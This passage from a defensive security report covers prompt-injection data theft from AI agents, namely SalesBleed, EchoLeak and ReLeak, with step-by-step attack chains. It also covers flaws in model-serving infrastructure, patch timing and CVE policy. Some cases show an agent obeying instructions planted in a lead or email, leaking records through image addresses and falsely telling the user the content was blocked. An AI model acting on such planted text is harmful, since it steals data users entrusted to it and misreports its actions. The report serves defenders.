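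Agents can also leak data by putting their work somewhere public. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that AI agents left more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories, including images of customer records and unreleased features. A rule about where an agent may publish would have stopped this, unlike controls aimed only at malicious instructions.

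### SalesBleed

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and Agentforce is its platform for AI agents that work with those records. A standard feature, Web-to-Lead, stores entries from a public web form as leads (possible customers). This setup closely resembles the original records assistant.

It had already failed once. In July 2025 the security company Noma reported ForcedLeak, an indirect injection through the same kind of form, according to The Hacker News (2025). Part of the problem was an expired domain that attackers could have exploited. Salesforce secured the domain again and began enforcing Trusted URLs, an allow-list of destinations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

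A year later, Zenity's researchers bypassed Trusted URLs with an attack they called SalesBleed, which they published on 24 September 2026. The account below combines Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, with Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*.

1. The attacker submits a lead through the public form, with instructions hidden in it. No account or password is necessary. Salesforce stores the lead as an ordinary record, where it may sit unnoticed for a long time.
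2. An employee asks Agentforce to process the lead.
3. The agent reads the planted text as part of its task. It uses its Query Records tool to fetch other leads and accounts that the employee is allowed to see.
4. The agent writes an image address that contains the stolen details. Zenity used company names, deal sizes and email addresses, but the tool could have reached much more.
5. Trusted URLs should remove the image. It mishandles certain domain endings and special sequences of characters, so the image gets through.
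6. The employee's browser tries to load the image and the data leave. Agentforce may still tell the employee that security policy has blocked the content.

Antipov describes the leak as a browser's request for an image, whereas Poireault describes it as DNS-based. Both may be right, since a browser normally looks up a domain before requesting anything from it. A filter that blocks the image request but permits the DNS lookup still lets up to 143 bytes out at a time.

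The false "blocked" message is the most worrying detail because an employee who saw it would have had no reason to report anything. The planted lead also stayed in the database, so the instructions could work again each time someone asked about it.

Two related flaws involved Slack. In one, the agent posted a link containing the data, and Slack immediately fetched it to build a preview, so the data left without a click or a web page. In the other, an agent could reply in Slack discussions without asking anyone or making clear who had started the message. An outsider could have used this flaw to send phishing messages that appeared to come from inside the company.

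Zenity reported the problems on 1 June. Salesforce fully repaired the link filter on 18 August, 78 days later, according to Poireault. Antipov writes that this repair was confirmed on 19 August and the repair to the whole chain on 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default.

SalesBleed was a demonstration, and neither Poireault nor Antipov mentions a victim. However, a real theft could have gone unnoticed, because the software could report a successful theft as a blocked one. The products had real customers, and an attacker needed only a public form.

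### EchoLeak, Atlassian and ReLeak

EchoLeak is the best-known earlier case. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that works across a company's email and files. The attacker sent an email that the victim did not have to open. Copilot read it while working on something else and put private data into an image address.

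Copilot's allow-list did not stop the image from loading because it included Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams domains, through which the attacker could pass the request on to an outside server (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Aim Labs published a working proof of concept.

An allow-list of web destinations cannot stop an attack that takes place entirely inside a trusted product. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks demonstrated such an attack on the connector that lets AI models use Atlassian's products, which Atlassian now offers as the Rovo MCP Server. An outsider files a support ticket containing instructions. When a support engineer asks an assistant to deal with the ticket, the assistant gathers internal data and writes it into the same ticket, where the outsider can read it.

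Cato bought Aim Security, and in December 2026 the same team examined Copilot again. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attacks that each start with an email. The details in this table come from *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) and *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026).

| Where Copilot put the data | What sent it out | Date of Microsoft's fix |
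|---|---|---|
| An image address in its answer | The browser loaded the image through Bing, whose servers passed the data on | 15 November |
| A link in a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file it had created | Microsoft's background processing of the saved file | 11 November |
| A Python program in its sandbox | The program, after getting past the network restrictions | 17 September |

In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described an earlier Copilot attack that also used Bing and could steal emails and login codes after one click. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the attack combined prompt injection with a timing flaw in the code that strips dangerous markup and a flaw that let the attacker use Bing's servers to make requests. ReLeak used a similar relay but did not need the click.

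In Cato's tests of the file route, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation had ended, whether or not the employee opened the file. Someone watching the chat window would not have seen it leave. The sandbox route sent data out even though Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such environments have no network traffic in or out.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published, so the public record for all these cases consists of researchers' demonstrations. These are strong evidence that the channels work against widely sold products, but almost no evidence of how often criminals use them. That offers companies little reassurance, because finding the gaps is getting easier. Cato's researchers had AI agents write the test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt.

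### Six controls and how they have failed

**Permission-aware retrieval** gives the model only what the current user may read. The search index stores a list of permitted readers with each passage, and ordinary code removes forbidden passages before passing the rest to the model. The code should check permissions when the user asks a question. If it relies on a copy of the permissions made overnight, someone who left a project this morning can keep reading its files until tomorrow.

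This control prevents the salary-review accident but does little against injection. In SalesBleed and ReLeak, the assistants stayed within the employee's permissions, and the attacker stole what the employee could see, which may be nearly everything if the employee is a finance director.

**A ban on automatic fetching** stops the image attack at the last step. If the output can't be limited to plain text, application code can delete images from it, and the page can also send the browser a Content Security Policy, which lists the servers the browser may load content from. The browser's check is more reliable because it applies to the actual request, so it still works if the application's filter parses an address incorrectly.

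The policy governs only the browser, so it does not cover Slack's previews or Microsoft's file processing, which fetched addresses from other machines. A useful ban on such requests has to cover every program that handles the model's output, including those that run after the user has left. Even then, ordinary links can still leak data when someone clicks them.

**Allow-lists of destinations** have the worst record of the six. A trusted domain can expire, as in ForcedLeak. It can also forward requests elsewhere, as SharePoint, Teams and Bing did, or store text where an outsider can read it, which was enough for the Atlassian attack. The code that checks the list can also parse an address incorrectly when the browser parses it correctly, which was the first step in SalesBleed.

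The company can avoid most of this by listing complete addresses instead of whole domains, and by not letting the model write the addresses itself. The model outputs "help page 3", and ordinary code inserts the link to that page. An injection could still make the model pick the wrong help page, but it could not add a customer's details to the address. This works for the records assistant, which might need twenty links, but not for a research assistant, which has to link to pages that nobody listed in advance.

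**Blocking external name resolution** closes the DNS channel for servers. The machines that run the model, its tools and any generated code use a resolver that answers only for the few internal names they need, and a firewall blocks all other outgoing traffic. Blocking web traffic alone isn't enough, because an unrestricted resolver would still forward DNS queries to the attacker's name server.

The ReLeak sandbox shows that a supplier's sandbox may not be as isolated as promised, so the company should test the isolation. Blocking name lookups on servers does not protect employees' browsers, which need to look up names to work. The ban on automatic fetching has to protect them instead, so it should include the lookups that some browsers make in advance for links on a page. A page can signal the browser to turn these off.

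**Confirmation before sending** requires a person to approve a message before it goes out. People approve things without reading them, and a software flaw can also let data out before they approve anything. Antipov's account of SalesBleed mentions a flaw in Amazon's Kiro through which data could reach an attacker's server before the user pressed the permission button. The program that sends the message should therefore be unable to send it without approval. It should also show the user the recipient and the final text, with the full address of every link, because a link's label can hide an address that contains data.

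**Data-loss scanning** searches outgoing text for patterns such as card numbers. It misses data that has been encoded and numbers split across two messages, and a scanner that reads only text would miss the customer records in Corvin's screenshots. It is still useful against accidental leaks, because employees and models rarely encode data they leak by mistake. Companies can also add a few invented customers to the database and raise an alarm whenever one of the invented names appears in outgoing text.

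### What a baseline can require outright

A requirement can be absolute if ordinary code enforces it and an assessor can show that it fails with a single counterexample. Four of the controls meet both conditions, at least for an assistant with a narrow job, but confirmation meets them only in part.

| Requirement | Absolute? | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval returns only what the current user may read | Yes | Some useful answers, until file owners correct their permissions |
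| No program automatically fetches an outside address that the model wrote | Yes | Web images and link previews |
| Links come only from a list of complete addresses, and code inserts them | Yes for narrow assistants; unworkable for research assistants | Links to anything new |
| Servers that run the model, tools and generated code cannot contact or look up outside names | Yes, unless a tool needs the internet | Live data and software downloads in generated code |
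| A person confirms each outgoing message | The step can be absolute; the person's attention cannot | Time on every message |
| A scanner checks outgoing text | No | Delays and false alarms |

A research assistant or an agent that shops online cannot meet the third and fourth requirements. Whether or not its allow-list is called "strict", its owner could either keep it away from private data or accept in writing that a successful injection may be able to send out whatever the agent can read.

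An assessor can test the records assistant's ban on fetching by registering a domain, putting the address of an image on that domain in a test enquiry, and asking the assistant to repeat the address in a draft. The domain's web and DNS logs should stay empty. The assessor should keep checking them for at least ten minutes after closing the draft, because a shorter test would have missed ReLeak's file attack.

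## Weaknesses in the software around the model

Permission checks, link filters and blocks on outside name lookups are software, so an attacker who takes over the machine they run on can switch them off. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws that could allow such a takeover in nearly every part of the model path. Most were familiar mistakes in new products, such as a missing login check. The known attacks mainly hit gateways and workflow builders that anyone on the internet could reach, and some began within a day of a flaw's publication. The 14-day patch deadline borrowed from the NCSC is much too long for components like these.

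### Model files that run code when opened

A model file consists mostly of weights, the numbers a model learned in training, and a loader reads them into memory when the service starts. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can save almost any kind of object. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can run an attacker's code.

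PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running models, has a setting called `weights_only` to reduce this danger. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that the setting is meant to restrict loading to simple data such as lists, dictionaries and tensors (grids of numbers). In 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the setting on. Zhou's advisory, reproduced in Docker's *CVE-2025-32434*, says PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe, so careful teams were relying on it. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 and lists every version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixes it.

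Using a file format that contains no instructions is safer than filtering one that does. Expel, a security company, recommends safetensors, which stores a model's weights and a short description of how to arrange them. A safetensors loader can still have bugs, but the format provides no way for a file to call a function.

The model files a company downloads contain more than weights. They also specify an activation function (one of the steps in the model's arithmetic), which the inference server vLLM loads. vLLM had a check to stop the files from specifying something dangerous, but its programmers wrote it as an `assert`, a Python statement meant for catching programming mistakes. Python skips every `assert` in optimised mode, which an administrator might switch on to make the server a little faster, with no reason to think it affected security. With the check skipped, an attacker could run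 code on the server by publishing a malicious model for others to load, according to the NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database. The flaw, CVE-2026-41523, affects versions before 0.22.0.

If the records assistant loaded a malicious model, the attacker's code would have the same rights as the inference server. The code could read every enquiry and customer record that passed through the server, and rewrite drafts before staff saw them. The baseline should require weights in a format that cannot run code, and require the company to load each new model first on an isolated machine with no passwords, customer data or outside connections. If a model comes only as a pickle file, the company can convert it on that machine and move only the converted file to the live server.

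### Chat templates that run as programs

Many model developers write their chat templates in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. The inference server runs the template to produce each prompt. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that isolates the template from the rest of the server. Without that mode, a template can access ordinary Python functions and run commands.

SGLang, another open-source inference server, left the sandbox off in the code for reranking, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes how an attacker could exploit this (CVE-2026-5760):

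1. The attacker publishes a model in GGUF, a format that stores the weights and the template in one file. The template contains hidden code and a phrase that leads SGLang to the faulty part of its program.
2. A company downloads the model and loads it. The hidden code does not run yet.
3. Someone sends a request to the reranking service.
4. SGLang runs the template to format the request, and the attacker's code runs with it.

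Because of the delay, a company that tests the model only by loading it on an isolated machine would see nothing wrong. The company also has to send requests to every service it plans to use.

CERT/CC got no reply from SGLang's maintainers and had no patch when it disclosed the flaw in April 2026. A fix seems to have followed, since Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected. CISA's assessment, in GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), recorded a working demonstration but no attacks. The Hacker News notes that researchers had already found the same weakness in vLLM and in the package llama_cpp_python, where its severity was 9.7.

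Because several products made this mistake independently, the baseline should treat every chat template as code. That means a programmer reads each template before use, the company keeps an approved copy, and the server loads that copy instead of the one in the model file.

Templates are worth reviewing even with the sandbox on. A template determines which words appear under the developer's marker, so a tampered one could add a sentence to the developer's instructions in every prompt without running any forbidden command. A classifier that screened only the enquiries would miss the added sentence.

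### Inference servers

Inference servers decode the contents of the requests they receive, so they have the same problems as any program that opens untrusted files. In CVE-2026-22778, an attacker could combine two bugs to take over a vLLM server.

Operating systems place a program's data at random locations in memory so that an attacker who can corrupt memory does not know which addresses to target. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing a memory address. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* estimates that this reduced the attacker's guesses from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then use a second bug, in a JPEG2000 image decoder, to write past the end of an allocated block of memory and run commands.

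GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack that sends a malicious video address to a server running a video model. A default vLLM installation has no login check, and GitLab considers the attack feasible even on a server that requires a key. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because exploiting it requires no login or user action. The flaw affects vLLM from version 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the official record, showed no known exploitation on 3 February 2026, the day after publication.

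The records assistant reads only text, so its inference server should refuse images, audio and video. ETSI's provision on unneeded functions already supports that requirement. The server should also accept connections only from the application code and return error messages that reveal nothing about its internals.

Companies may not know they are running vLLM. The NVD's record for the `assert` flaw lists several Red Hat products that contain vLLM, including Red Hat AI Inference Server. The second bug in the video attack was in a decoder that vLLM gets from other projects. A company whose inventory listed only "Red Hat AI Inference Server" would not have known from it to act on either warning.

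### Gateways and the keys they hold

When a company rents models from several suppliers, its gateway checks logins and also stores the secret keys used to access and pay for those models. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, is a common choice. Clark writes in *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) that a single entry in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a monthly spending cap of tens of thousands of dollars, an Anthropic key with administrator rights and a credential for Amazon's cloud.

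CVE-2026-42208 exposed that database to anyone who could reach the gateway, even without a valid key. LiteLLM checked a caller's key by pasting it into the text of a database command, which allowed SQL injection. Version 1.83.7 fixed the flaw with a parameterised query.

Clark, who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, recorded an attacker going straight to the three most valuable tables, which held the keys LiteLLM issues to its users, the suppliers' keys and the gateway's settings. When one table name failed, the attacker retried it with LiteLLM's exact capitalization, so the attacker, or an AI model helping with the attack, had probably read the source code. Clark saw no sign that the attacker used any stolen keys, but still advises anyone who had a vulnerable gateway on the internet to treat its database as compromised.

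A month earlier, on 24 March 2026, attackers had uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM itself, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. The malicious code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent these to a domain that looked like LiteLLM's own. The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a tool they used to scan their software for security problems.

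Forty minutes was long enough to cause a lot of damage because automated build systems install packages all day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations and affected about 434,000 build pipelines (Willing, 2026, *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach*). Both figures estimate exposure, and the number of organisations that lost secrets may be much smaller.

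Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to exact versions. Anyone who installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes without specifying a version could have received a malicious one. So could anyone who installed another AI tool that depends on LiteLLM, even if they didn't know it did.

Hashes and signatures protect against slightly different things. A company that had recorded the hash of version 1.82.6 would have rejected the malicious packages, but a hash that PyPI published alongside those packages would have matched them. A digital signature shows that someone with a particular secret key approved the file, so an attacker who takes over only the upload account cannot produce one. LiteLLM has signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0 and advises users to get the key for checking them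 from a specific commit, which nobody can alter without changing its identifier.

The baseline should require pinned versions and recorded hashes for everything the company installs, and signature checks where a project signs its releases. It can also delay routine updates by a few days. Even a one-day delay would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM versions, although security fixes can't wait that long.

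Gateways also need limits on what a thief could do with their keys. Microsoft (2026) recommends giving each team its own key with a spending limit, and keeping the suppliers' keys in a dedicated secret store instead of in the gateway's settings. These measures help, but a gateway still has to hold a key in memory to use it. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports attackers querying LiteLLM's running program for its master key. For the records assistant, the simplest protection is to keep the customer database password off the gateway.

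### Workflow builders

Workflow builders let people assemble an AI application by dragging boxes around a screen, and the boxes can contain code. These products are designed to run users' code, so a weak login check is enough to let a stranger run code too.

Langflow had such a weakness in a feature for sharing applications with the public. The feature was meant to work without a login, but it also let visitors supply a new definition of the application, including Python code, which the server then ran. An attacker needed only one web request. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* gives this flaw, CVE-2026-33017, a severity of 9.3 and reports that version 1.9.0 fixes it. Expel examined six exploited or high-risk flaws in Langflow and traced them all to the server running code or workflows without properly checking who had made the request. In one, Langflow checked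 that a user had logged in but not that the user owned the workflow.

Microsoft investigated break-ins at two similar products. In Kestra, which automates sequences of tasks, the attacker probably bypassed the login and created a malicious workflow. The workflow could reach the control socket for Docker, which runs applications in separate containers. The attacker could use the socket to read other containers' settings, which often include passwords. A sandbox provides very little isolation if code inside it can reach this socket.

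The second product was RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents. The attacker changed its startup code to capture each new supplier key as an administrator entered it. A company that noticed the break-in and immediately replaced its keys through RAGFlow would have given the attacker the new keys too. The baseline's instructions for a compromised system should therefore put rebuilding the server before replacing the keys.

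The records assistant does not need a workflow builder because its steps never vary. Companies that use one for experiments should keep it off the internet and away from live customer data.

### Connectors

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A program that offers tools through it is called an MCP server. When an application starts an MCP server on its own machine, the standard has it run a command from the connector's configuration, so anyone who can supply a configuration can run a command on that machine.

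LiteLLM let users test a connector before saving it. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, the test accepted a full configuration from anyone with a valid key, including users with very few rights, and ran the command it contained on the gateway. Starlette, the web framework inside LiteLLM, had a flaw that could let an attacker bypass the login check (CVE-2026-48710). Researchers at Horizon3.ai confirmed that an attacker could combine the two flaws to run commands without a key.

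Microsoft found a LiteLLM gateway that an attacker had probably entered this way. The attacker took the keys and passwords from the gateway's settings, then used one of the passwords to copy more keys from the database. The attacker also installed a cryptocurrency miner and set up a way to log back in. Installing the patch at that point would have fixed the original vulnerability without removing the attacker's access.

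Version 1.83.7 of LiteLLM restricted the connector test to administrators. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a later flaw, CVE-2026-59822, which let an attacker use a made-up token to start an MCP session and possibly reach the tools behind it. Version 1.84.0 fixed it. Expel reports a weakness in Flowise, another workflow builder, much like the one in LiteLLM's connector test. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists attacks on internet-facing MCP servers as one of three patterns the company observed on its decoy servers.

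A baseline should let only administrators add or change connectors, and only from a fixed list of commands. Each connector should have its own account, limited to the data its tools need. The records assistant now uses ordinary code to fetch the customer's record, so the company can switch MCP off.

### How long a patch rule leaves a system exposed

Langflow's maintainers published their advisory on 17 March 2026 at 20:05 UTC. The first attack on Sysdig's decoy servers came just under 20 hours later, according to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). Within 25 hours of the advisory, an attacker was stealing the server's settings. Nobody had published a working exploit, and Sysdig concluded that the attackers built theirs from the advisory.

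Clark's 36 hours for LiteLLM run from Friday 24 April, when the SQL injection advisory appeared in GitHub's global database, which feeds many companies' automatic alerts. The maintainers had published the advisory on their own page four days earlier, on Monday evening, so anyone watching that page had over five days before the first attack. A company that relied on the alerts and had no weekend cover would have been attacked before anyone read the warning.

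The exposure under a patch rule is the time from the first attack to the patch deadline. The table assumes that a fix is available when the patch period starts and that the company uses all the time the rule allows.

| Flaw and start of the clock | First recorded attack | 30-day rule | 14-day rule | 72-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, from the advisory | 20 hours | 29.2 days exposed | 13.2 days | 52 hours |
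| LiteLLM, from GitHub's database | 36 hours | 28.5 days | 12.5 days | 36 hours |
| LiteLLM, from the maintainers' advisory | 127 hours | 24.7 days | 8.7 days | None, with 55 hours to spare |

These are only two flaws, and they became well known partly because the attacks came so quickly. The times come from one company's observations, so attackers may have reached other servers sooner, and some exposed servers might have escaped for weeks. But for the first month, a 30-day rule would leave a company almost as exposed as having no rule. Even a 72-hour rule would leave more than two days of exposure in the Langflow case. Taking a server off the public internet protects it better than shortening the deadline, because no realistic deadline can protect a server that strangers can reach within a day.

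### Expel's 4.2 per cent

Expel reports, however, that only 4.2% of AI-related CVEs show evidence of exploitation. That figure is less reliable than it looks, but if it is correct, a company that rushed to fix every flaw would waste most of its effort.

Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs across 50 suppliers' products and counts 33 with evidence of exploitation, or about 2.6%. The published percentage is higher, and only makes sense if Expel divided by the roughly 775 CVEs in the ten tools it examined closely, which gives about 4.3%.

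The figure of 33 also depends partly on how Expel presented its findings. Expel lists the top three flaws for each of nine tools and the top six for Langflow, for a total of 33, so one of those nine tools with ten exploited flaws would still have contributed only three. But Expel accepts a published demonstration or a high predicted chance of exploitation as evidence, so some of the 33 may never have been used in an attack. The 4.2% could therefore be too high or too low.

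CISA's KEV catalogue is a better guide to actual attacks. By 19 August 2026, Expel had found eleven AI-related entries in it, equal to less than 1% of the CVEs it tracks. Eleven is a minimum, because the catalogue lists only flaws that CISA knows have been exploited. Six were in Langflow, two were in LiteLLM and none were in PyTorch, SGLang or vLLM. CISA added another LiteLLM flaw on 2 September, along with the ones in Starlette and Kestra.

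Expel's main point still holds, since attackers use few of these flaws. But an average over 50 suppliers is little reassurance to a company running an exposed Langflow server. Severity scores would not have identified the urgent flaws either. The PyTorch, Langflow and LiteLLM SQL injection flaws all score 9.3. Yet the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimated the chance of an attack in the next 30 days at about 0.2% for PyTorch and 99.8% for Langflow. Langflow was more exposed because a stranger could attack it directly, whereas the PyTorch attack needed someone to load a malicious file.

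### Deadlines tied to known attacks

The US government now uses similar reasoning for its own systems. In June 2026 CISA (2026) replaced its previous patching rules for federal agencies with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. ExecutiveGov lists the four questions that set the deadline:

- Can the public reach the system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate the whole attack?
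- How much control would the attacker gain?

Agencies have three days to patch a flaw that meets all four criteria, and two weeks or two months for less urgent ones, according to Paubox. In some cases they also have to check whether an attacker got in before they applied the patch. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, wrote on LinkedIn that three-day deadlines would be frequent and that he was "dubious" about applying them across more than a hundred agencies, CyberScoop reports.

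The catalogue is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it comes too late to be the only trigger. CISA listed the Langflow flaw on 25 March, a week after the first attack, and gave agencies until 8 April, as SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* records. The LiteLLM SQL injection entered the catalogue on 8 May, 12 days after Clark saw the first attempt, with a deadline of 11 May. The baseline for the records assistant could set these deadlines instead:

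| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can reach the component, and the flaw needs no login | Block the route or switch off the component the same day; patch within 72 hours |
| The flaw is in the KEV catalogue, and outsiders cannot reach the component | Patch within 72 hours of the listing |
| Any other flaw with a severity of 7 or more | Patch within 14 days, as the NCSC requires |

The time limit in the first row should run from the maintainers' own advisory. Somebody has to subscribe to each component's advisories, because general databases can lag by days. The second row may be stricter than necessary, and a company with many systems might prefer 14 days, but the records assistant has few enough components to make the stricter limit manageable.

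### When no patch exists

A company with no patch has to keep attackers from reaching the flaw, usually by switching off the faulty feature if it can. A company that didn't use SGLang's reranking could block that service without losing anything. Sysdig suggested doing the same with Langflow's public applications, and Help Net Security mentions blocking LiteLLM's connector test. A company that needs the feature can restrict it to an internal network or put a separate login check in front of it.

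Clark suggests that LiteLLM users who can't patch should screen for attacks by rejecting any key that contains quotation marks, brackets or database keywords. This filter is more reliable than a deny-list for prompt injection because genuine keys have a fixed format, so it won't reject them. According to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's maintainers also offered a setting that turns off error logs, so that attackers can't reach the faulty query through them. A company that uses this setting would presumably lose some of the records it would need to investigate an attack.

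If a flaw is exploited through a malicious model file, the company can stop loading new models until a fix is available. The model it already runs is as safe as before, provided its hash still matches.

If none of this is possible, the owner of the residual risk has to decide whether to turn the whole system off. With the system off, company staff could write replies themselves for a week. The baseline should name who can make the shutdown decision on a weekend.

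### Which requirements are new

Most of the controls apply ordinary software security to components that companies have tended to overlook. Clark notes that application teams often set up gateways without a security review.

| Requirement | Ordinary or new | How an assessor can check it |
|---|---|---|
| An inventory of every component and its version, including the libraries inside it | Ordinary | Compare one running server with the list |
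| The model file, its source and its chat template in the same inventory | New | Ask who approved the template, and when |
| Pinned versions, recorded hashes and signature checks for software | Ordinary | Substitute an altered package and see whether installation stops |
| The same checks for the model file and template | New objects, ordinary method | Change one character of the template and restart the service |
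| Weights in a format that cannot run code | New | Look at the file type and the loader's settings |
| Loading and testing each new model in isolation | Ordinary method, rarely applied to models | Try to reach the internet from the test machine |
| No public access to gateways, inference servers, builders or connectors | Ordinary | Scan the company's addresses from outside |
| Separate, limited credentials for each component | Ordinary | List what each account can read |
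| Patch deadlines that depend on exposure and known attacks | Ordinary | Compare the dates of advisories and installations |

A vulnerability scanner cannot replace the inventory. Expel checked whether three leading scanners could identify the 33 flaws it had singled out, and found average coverage of 60%. Coverage was only 22% for flaws in software from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. It was 94% for the KEV entries, but flaws are added to that list only after attackers have exploited them.

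Signing a model file also gives less assurance than signing a program, because nobody can review billions of weights the way a programmer can review source code before signing it. A model that learned hidden behaviour in training would pass every check in the table, so the limits on what the model can read and send have to cover that case.

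## Deciding what counts as a vulnerability and how severe it is

A patch deadline only helps with a flaw that somebody has classified as a vulnerability. If a supplier treats a report of the flaw as odd model behaviour, its security team may never see the report. The flaw then gets no CVE identifier for other companies' scanners to check against. If the supplier accepts the report, the severity score influences whether customers fix the flaw within days or leave it for months.

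The CVE Program's rules handle most language-model flaws reasonably well because they depend on harm to security, not on whether AI was involved. But suppliers apply the rules unevenly to hosted services, and the rules exclude systems a company builds only for itself. A baseline therefore needs its own way to classify reports.

### What earns a flaw a CVE identifier

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation allowed to issue CVE identifiers. Many CNAs are suppliers that assign identifiers to flaws in their own products. All CNAs must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August.

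The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should issue an identifier if it has reasonable evidence of such a flaw, the flaw is or will be public, and the product falls within the CNA's scope. The lack of a fix is not a reason to refuse, including for prompt injection.

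Several other rules affect language-model systems:

- Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability (4.1.2).
- Insecure default settings usually should count. Well-understood changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not (4.1.3).
- Getting past "inherently imperfect" detection should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or the product implements it wrongly (4.1.6). Rewording an injection until a classifier misses it is therefore not enough.
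- A CNA must not decide solely on the basis that a product uses AI or runs in the cloud (4.2.3).
- Products that were never publicly available should not get identifiers (4.2.10).
- A CNA that still can't decide after an honest effort should issue the identifier (4.4.3).

The company behind the records assistant wrote its own application code and never released it. A flaw in that code would get no CVE identifier, however serious it was, whereas a flaw in the open-source inference server would.

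Rule 4.2.14 covers a product that is vulnerable because of how it uses another product. Each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use the other product; otherwise, they all share one. For prompt injection, the answer depends on whether anyone can safely use a language model on untrusted text. If nobody could, a single identifier might cover every assistant, and their owners would learn nothing from it. But limits enforced by ordinary code make such use reasonably secure, at least for narrow jobs, so separate identifiers make more sense. The rules also recommend separate identifiers when the CNA is unsure.

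The supplier's own CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) usually gets the first chance to decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises other CNAs. If the flaw is still private and the CNA finds no vulnerability, the person who reported it has to use the dispute process to challenge that decision.

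An AI working group in the CVE Program is slowly developing more specific guidance. The group surveyed its members on which AI flaws deserve identifiers and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Program (2025). By October 2025 it had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files, but no final version seems to have appeared. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record the group's view that most problems arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves.

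Early on, the group drew a still-useful distinction between injections that only get past detection and those that cause an ordinary security failure, such as exposing personal data (Keller, *No CVE, no problem?*). Only the second kind would normally qualify for an identifier.

### NVIDIA's case against identifiers for models

The chip maker NVIDIA, which also publishes software for running models, goes further than the working group. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes an argument that runs roughly like this:

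1. A CVE identifier is for a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it.
3. When an attacker misleads a model or extracts its training data, the model is still computing outputs as designed. The failure lies in the application that gave the attacker unrestricted access or did not check the output.
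4. When a model file runs malicious code, the fault lies in the file format or the loader.
5. An identifier should help people find and fix one specific flaw. Every model is open to these families of attack, so an identifier for one model would only restate that fact.
6. Identifiers therefore belong to frameworks and applications.

NVIDIA makes an exception for deliberately poisoned weights. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. That flaw is in one particular file, which users can identify and delete. NVIDIA thinks a vulnerability identifier may be justified in this case, although it often prefers checks on where the file came from.

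Premise 3 is right about where most fixes go. If a draft can leak data through an image address, the company can block the image without changing the model. But NVIDIA also compares these attacks to SQL injection. That comparison overstates what application developers can do, because prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query.

Premise 5 is weaker, because models differ greatly in how often they follow injected instructions. Amazon's GCVE record for the Kiro Web flaw lists five models as examples of models that made the attack possible, which is information someone could use when choosing a model. Still, the identifier is for Kiro Web, where Amazon made the fix, so the case supports NVIDIA's conclusion even though it undermines premise 5.

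### What users of hosted services lose

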